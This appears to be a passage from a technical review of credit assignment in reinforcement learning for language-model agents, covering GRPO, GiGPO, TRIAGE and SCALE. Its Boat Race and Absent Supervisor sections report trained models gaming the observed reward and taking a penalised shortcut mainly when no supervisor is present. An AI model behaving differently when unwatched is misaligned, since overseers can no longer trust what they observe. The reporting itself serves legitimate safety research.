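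A novelty bonus is also an extra reward, though, and one that is too large can stop the agent from learning the original task. On a small 5-by-5 version of DoorKey, PPO succeeded in 99.8% of episodes without a bonus. In a separate set of runs, it succeeded in 100% with a small novelty bonus, 14.8% with one ten times larger and 4.5% with one fifty times larger. An experimenter who tracked only the total reward, including the bonus, could miss this collapse, so it is important to record success on the original task separately.

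## What happens when language-model agents are trained on late rewards

A language model acts as an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes and sends back the results as text. Developers train such agents on tasks such as shopping on a website or fixing a software bug, and often give one reward at the end for success. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) says a typical attempt takes 10 to more than 100 turns. The text is often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If one wrong command on turn 3 makes the attempt fail, and training applies the final reward equally to everything the agent did, it penalizes dozens of correct later commands as much as the wrong one.

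### Scoring attempts against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, applies the reward in this way. It comes from the DeepSeekMath project, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and works in four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point.
2. Each attempt receives a reward.
3. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
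4. The update makes every token the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Using the group average as the baseline saves memory because no critic has to be trained. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes a version that scores each token by the rewards for later steps, but that version needs a source of intermediate rewards.

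Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the harder fork, where it can fail on any of the nine moves after the right turn. The bait gives a reward of 0.5, the goal gives 1 and a failure gives 0, with no discounting.

| Result of the eight attempts | Score for the bait | Score for failing | Score for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bait, 2 failures | +0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| 6 bait, 1 failure, 1 goal | 0 | −2 | +2 |
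| 8 bait | 0 | – | – |

In the first group, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.217. Both right turns get −1.73, although turning right is the only way to reach the goal. This is a fair judgement of the current policy, because turning right gets less reward until the model can survive the corridor. But the correct moves before each failure also get −1.73, so the model becomes less likely to survive the next time.

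A single success in the second group changes this. The two right turns get +2 and −2, which cancel out. At the cell where one attempt failed and the other continued, the update favours the correct move, so later trips are more likely to succeed. In the third group, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the bait. With a bait of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the scores in the first group would still be +0.58 and −1.73. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that groups with little variation get disproportionately large updates, so the researchers sometimes leave the division out.

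As the model comes to prefer the bait, groups like the third one become more common. If the model turns right in 5% of attempts, all eight attempts take the bait in 66% of groups. At 1%, the figure is 92%. The updates therefore shrink to nothing, which is the form that the lock-in seen earlier in bandits and chains takes here. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) avoids wasted updates by collecting attempts with nonzero scores until it has a full batch, but this doesn't help when no attempt succeeds.

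### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng and colleagues designed GiGPO to give each action its own credit without a critic or extra attempts. It looks for states that occur more than once within a group, such as the same web page, and compares the discounted returns that followed each action taken there. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO as one of its training methods, writes the combined score as:

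A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

Aᴱ is the GRPO score for the whole attempt, Aˢ is the score from comparing actions in the same state, and ω is the weight on Aˢ. In effect, GiGPO adds a separate baseline for every state that recurs.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a page of search results in a simulated shop. One attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another moves to the next page and fails. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after opening the right item. The returns are then 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for moving to the next page. The order is correct, but only because discounting favours the action closer to the reward. The wrong click's return is still well above the average of 0.60, so the update reinforces that click.

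On the harder fork, GiGPO can't correct the credit for the first group in the table. At the fork, it compares six attempts that took the bait with two that turned right and failed, and again gives turning right −1.73. With ω = 1, the two penalties add up to −3.46, twice the original. Inside the corridor, both attempts have a return of zero, so comparing them gives no signal. Finer credit starts to help only when at least one attempt succeeds.

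In many tasks, agents do succeed some of the time. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 steps, and more than 9% on WebShop, the simulated shop.

### Boat Race and a reward that can't tell two routes apart

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested GRPO and GiGPO on tasks where language models get stuck on a worse strategy. They used text versions of the environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built for ordinary reinforcement learners. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The two are identical in some environments and deliberately different in others.

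Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four attempts and at most 50 moves per attempt. They concluded that the main problem was exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately and committed to it before discovering the better policy. The evidence for this varies greatly between environments.

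The Boat Race track is a ring of eight cells, four of which contain arrows pointing clockwise. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a reward of −1 for each step and +3 for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction. The hidden score rises with each clockwise move and falls with each counter-clockwise one. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow cell. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

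A full lap earns the same observed reward as the loop. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models never tried a lap, but trying one wouldn't have helped. Stepping onto an arrow cell gives 3 − 1 = 2, and stepping off it gives −1. A boat going round the track alternates between arrow cells and plain ones, so it gets the same +2, −1 pattern as a boat in the loop. Both routes earn 25 over 50 steps, and their returns are equal at every discount factor. The loop is an optimal policy for the reward the models received, so neither better exploration nor finer credit assignment would give them a reason to leave it.

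Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, completed laps and averaged an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden score of 48.4. Its observed reward was about the same as that of the trained models that went back and forth, so the two behaviors tied in practice. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), PPO agents trained on the hidden score behaved well, but those trained on the observed reward found the loop by themselves.

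### A shortcut that pays only without a supervisor

In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The hidden score subtracts the penalty for crossing the tile whether or not the supervisor is present, because the designers want the agent to behave the same way in both cases.

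The table compares the two larger models before and after training. The 7-billion-parameter results for Absent Supervisor include only the two of three runs that learned the task. The 14-billion-parameter runs ended before the models had fully converged.

| Environment and model size | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |
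| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

Çağatan and Zhao emphasise that training opened a gap between the two measures. But the hidden score also rose in all four rows, because it includes task progress as well as safety, and the untrained models made very little progress.

Exploration can't explain the gap here either. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the detour, so a model that tried both would learn to take the shortcut. Leike and colleagues expected agents to fail such tests and acknowledged that scoring an agent on something it can't observe may seem unfair.

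The 14-billion-parameter model seems to have found the detour. Its hidden score is about 15 below its observed reward, and that gap is the average penalty it avoided by crossing the tile unsupervised. If it had crossed the tile as often under supervision, it would also have lost about 15 in observed reward. Its average before penalties would then have been about 55, but the goal gives only 50. So it must have crossed the tile less often when supervised, which is the best policy for the observed reward and the behaviour the environment tests for.

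Çağatan and Zhao also added a prompt that encouraged the model to explore. The model tried more routes at first, but settled on the shortcut once it found it. They conclude that the prompt delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. A model that had compared the routes and learned which one gave more reward would behave the same way.

### Island Navigation and the quickest way to stop losing

Island Navigation is a better test of their explanation, because reaching the goal clearly earns the most observed reward. It is an 8-by-6 grid, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) notes that entering the water ends the episode. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 50. GPT-5-mini averaged 46 without any training, the total for a four-move route.

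The smaller Qwen models headed for the water. Çağatan and Zhao read the models' attempts and found that they mistook water for the goal. GRPO then reinforced the mistake, because a short episode collects fewer penalties. If three attempts in a group of four end in the water after two moves and the fourth wanders for 50 moves, their rewards are −2, −2, −2 and −50. GRPO then scores the water attempts +0.58 and the wandering one −1.73, the same scores as for the bait and the failures on the fork.

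The 14-billion-parameter model had this problem before training. Its average reward was −2.1, which implies that it ended episodes after about two moves, much sooner than aimless wandering would.

If one of the four attempts reached the goal in four moves and the other three ended in the water, the successful attempt would earn a reward of 46 and score +1.73, while the others would each score −0.58. GRPO would then train the model toward the goal without needing to assign credit to individual moves. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal and earned about 45, which supports the view that the other models rarely or never reached it.

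GiGPO learned the same behaviour as GRPO on Island Navigation and Absent Supervisor. Çağatan and Zhao did not report GiGPO results for Boat Race. We should expect the match on Island Navigation if no attempt succeeds. On Absent Supervisor, GiGPO optimises the same observed reward as GRPO, so its failure to learn safe behaviour isn't evidence that it assigns credit badly.

Giving the agent successful trajectories, as in the small-grid control described earlier, would show whether exploration was the problem on Island Navigation. This control would be useless in Boat Race, because an added lap would earn only as much reward as the loop.

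A bonus for keeping token choices random didn't replace this control. A small bonus left the results unchanged, and one ten times larger made the model write incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that random tokens mostly vary the wording of an attempt, whereas finding a new route requires following a different plan for many moves.

### Where finer credit does help

Two other studies trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld and WebShop and found clear gains from finer-grained credit assignment. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses another language model to judge the role of each action. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCALE, which trains a critic to predict whether the agent will complete the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

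| Method | ALFWorld, *TRIAGE* | WebShop, *TRIAGE* | ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues | WebShop, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO | 81.7 | 71.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | 87.8 | 74.3 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| TRIAGE | 87.5 | 77.2 | – | – |
| SCALE | – | – | 97.4 | 83.8 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 8 to 13 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 4 to 7 on WebShop, so its advantage doesn't depend on its inventors' own tests.

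These results are compatible with the failures on Island Navigation, because the models here started with some successes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model completed 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks. If every task were equally hard, 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 4.1% of tasks, the figure would be 28%. The real shares are probably lower, since successes tend to cluster on easy tasks, but both models had some successes to learn from. *TRIAGE* also trains on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so a model can't earn a smaller reward without completing the task.

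### Judging the role of each action

*TRIAGE* aims to correct two errors in GRPO, which penalizes useful actions in failed attempts and reinforces harmful or pointless actions in successful ones. The *TRIAGE* judge reads each action with up to five steps before and after it, without seeing the final outcome, and assigns the action one of four roles.

| Role | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Buying the right item | +1 |
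| Useful exploration | Opening a container to see what is inside | +0.5 |
| No progress | Walking through an empty room | −0.1 |
| Regression | Repeating a click, or making a wrong edit | −0.5 |

The method multiplies the correction by a small weight, 0.2 on ALFWorld and WebShop, adds it to the GRPO score, and then rescales the scores across the batch. Because the weight is small, the final outcome still dominates. On the fork, even if the judge labelled the right turn as decisive, that turn's score would rise only from −1.73 to −1.53 before rescaling, so this correction can't overcome the bait by itself.

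Most of the benefit came from penalising regressions. Removing that penalty lowered success on ALFWorld from 87.5% to 81.4%, not far above GRPO, while removing the exploration bonus lowered it only to 85.8%. When the same judge gave a single progress score instead of a role, success was 84.8%, so some of the gain came from having any feedback on individual actions and some from the roles. On WebShop, the progress score reached 72.1%, compared with 77.2% for the roles. Agents there often click an option they have already selected, and a judge shown the earlier click can label the second one a regression.

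The method also depends heavily on the judge. When the same 8-billion-parameter judge was used with reasoning turned off, success fell to 76.8% on ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop, both below GRPO. The judge was mainly weak at finding regressions in successful attempts, where its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on 135 human-labelled actions was 29%, compared with 86% with reasoning. A weak judge poses the same danger as the reward models in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where false rewards made agents worse than no extra rewards did.

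*TRIAGE* ran each method ten times on ALFWorld and WebShop, which makes these comparisons more reliable than most in this area. On Search-QA, where the agent answers questions using a search tool, success rose from 43.3% to 48.1%, but with only one run per method. GiGPO can help little on this task because the retrieved documents become part of the state, so the same state almost never occurs twice.

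### Predicting success instead of return

Liu and colleagues first checked how well a standard PPO critic ranks actions. They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, and continued from each one several times to estimate its value. They then compared these estimates with the critic's ranking. The critic ranked pairs of actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its accuracy approached chance far from the end. When the reward is delayed, the agent depends on the critic most for these early actions.

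SCALE gives the critic a second output, which predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. An action that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a credit of +0.2, plus a share of each later change, with smaller shares for more distant changes. RUDDER also turns changes in a prediction into credit, but it replaces the reward with that credit, while SCALE adds its credit to the usual advantage.

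SCALE also gives this extra credit less weight when the critic's predictions are poor. Suppose half the attempts succeed. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. If the real critic has an average squared error of 0.15 and no overall bias, its error is 40% lower. SCALE calculates two measures of this kind, both 0.4 here, and multiplies them, so the extra credit gets 16% of its full weight. If no attempt succeeds, a well-trained critic predicts failure everywhere and the extra credit disappears.

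The gains extended to AppWorld, the simulated apps on which Selvakumar tested credit weighting. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO completed 26.7% of tasks, GRPO 31.7%, GiGPO 40.1% and SCALE 49.1%. But the new credit explains only part of SCALE's lead. When Liu and colleagues kept the second output but didn't use it for credit, the agent still completed 44.0%. Learning to predict success may also have improved the critic's estimates of return. The version without the second output completed 39.9%, 13 points more than the PPO baseline, so other differences between the two systems may have contributed too.

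### What a record of attempts can't settle

Both methods infer credit from what the agent did and saw. Zhang's survey shows that this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a website has a hidden setting that is on half the time. The agent happens to use tool A whenever it is on and tool B whenever it is off, and always succeeds. This record fits two different worlds:

- Tool A always works, while tool B fails when the setting is on.
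- Tool B always works, while tool A fails when the setting is off.

Switching from B to A would raise the success rate by half in the first world and lower it by half in the second. The records are identical, so no method that uses only the text, the actions and the rewards can determine which tool deserves credit.

An experimenter can solve this by restoring the exact state before an action, trying an alternative, and letting the same policy continue after each. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward then correctly estimates the action's effect relative to that alternative under that policy. Li and colleagues' φ-PPO also relied on being able to restart a simulator. Giving a language-model agent the earlier text again isn't enough, because the website, files or database may have changed. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 19 explicitly address the difficulty of replaying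 a situation.

### Boxes in corners and food in the wrong order

An agent can also take a worse route because it fails to foresee a move's consequences, even if it has never learned from a late reward. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In its Deadlock puzzles, a legal push can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the harm shows only later. In its Pacman test, as in the fork, the nearer prize is the wrong choice, because going for the nearer food first leaves no way to escape the ghost, while going for the farther food first leads to a solution.

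The researchers trained a model called Agima to write a move, generate a picture of the expected result, and use that picture to choose the next move. One version generated pictures for a single plan, while another could do so for two plans and compare them. A third model was trained only to write moves. All three were trained on expert solutions at this stage, without rewards, and had to plan the whole solution before receiving any real result. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

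| Test | Moves only | One imagined plan | Comparing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban Deadlock, 2 boxes | 12 | 22 | 60 |
| Sokoban Deadlock, 3 boxes | 5 | 39 | 48 |
| Sokoban Deadlock, 4 boxes | 1 | 27 | 24 |
| Pacman, 8 × 8 grid, 4 food items | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| Pacman, 10 × 10 grid, 8 food items | 0 | 5 | 12 |

Each Sokoban row covers 100 puzzles, so differences of a few points, such as 27% against 24%, could easily be due to chance. Comparing plans clearly helped with two boxes and on the smaller Pacman grid. No model had received a reward yet, so wrong credit assignment can't have caused these failures.

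A further experiment tested whether Agima failed because it predicted badly or because it chose badly. On a different set of hard puzzles, where Agima received a real observation after every five moves, the researchers replaced its imagined pictures with correct ones. Success in Pacman rose from 37% to 81%, so faulty predictions had caused many of the failures. Success in four-box Sokoban rose only from 40% to 43%, which suggests that Agima predicted the pushes well enough but still chose badly.

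The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on ordinary three-box puzzles, using groups of eight attempts and rewarding only solved puzzles. GRPO assigns credit especially badly in this setting because, if the third push causes a deadlock, the remaining moves get the same negative score as that push even though they can't affect the outcome. The model that wrote only moves went from almost no successes to about 15% on the training puzzles, but stayed near zero on the Deadlock tests. The models that imagined results improved substantially on both.

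Training also changed when Agima compared plans. Before training, the model had predicted that its first plan would fail in only 32% of the cases where it imagined a second. After 100 training steps, it had done so in 100% of them. After 200 steps, the researchers checked these predictions by carrying out the rejected plans, and at least 95% failed on every test set. GRPO had taught the model when to reconsider, even though it gave the same score to every word of an attempt. The experiment didn't test a method that assigns credit more finely, so it doesn't show whether one would have taught this faster.
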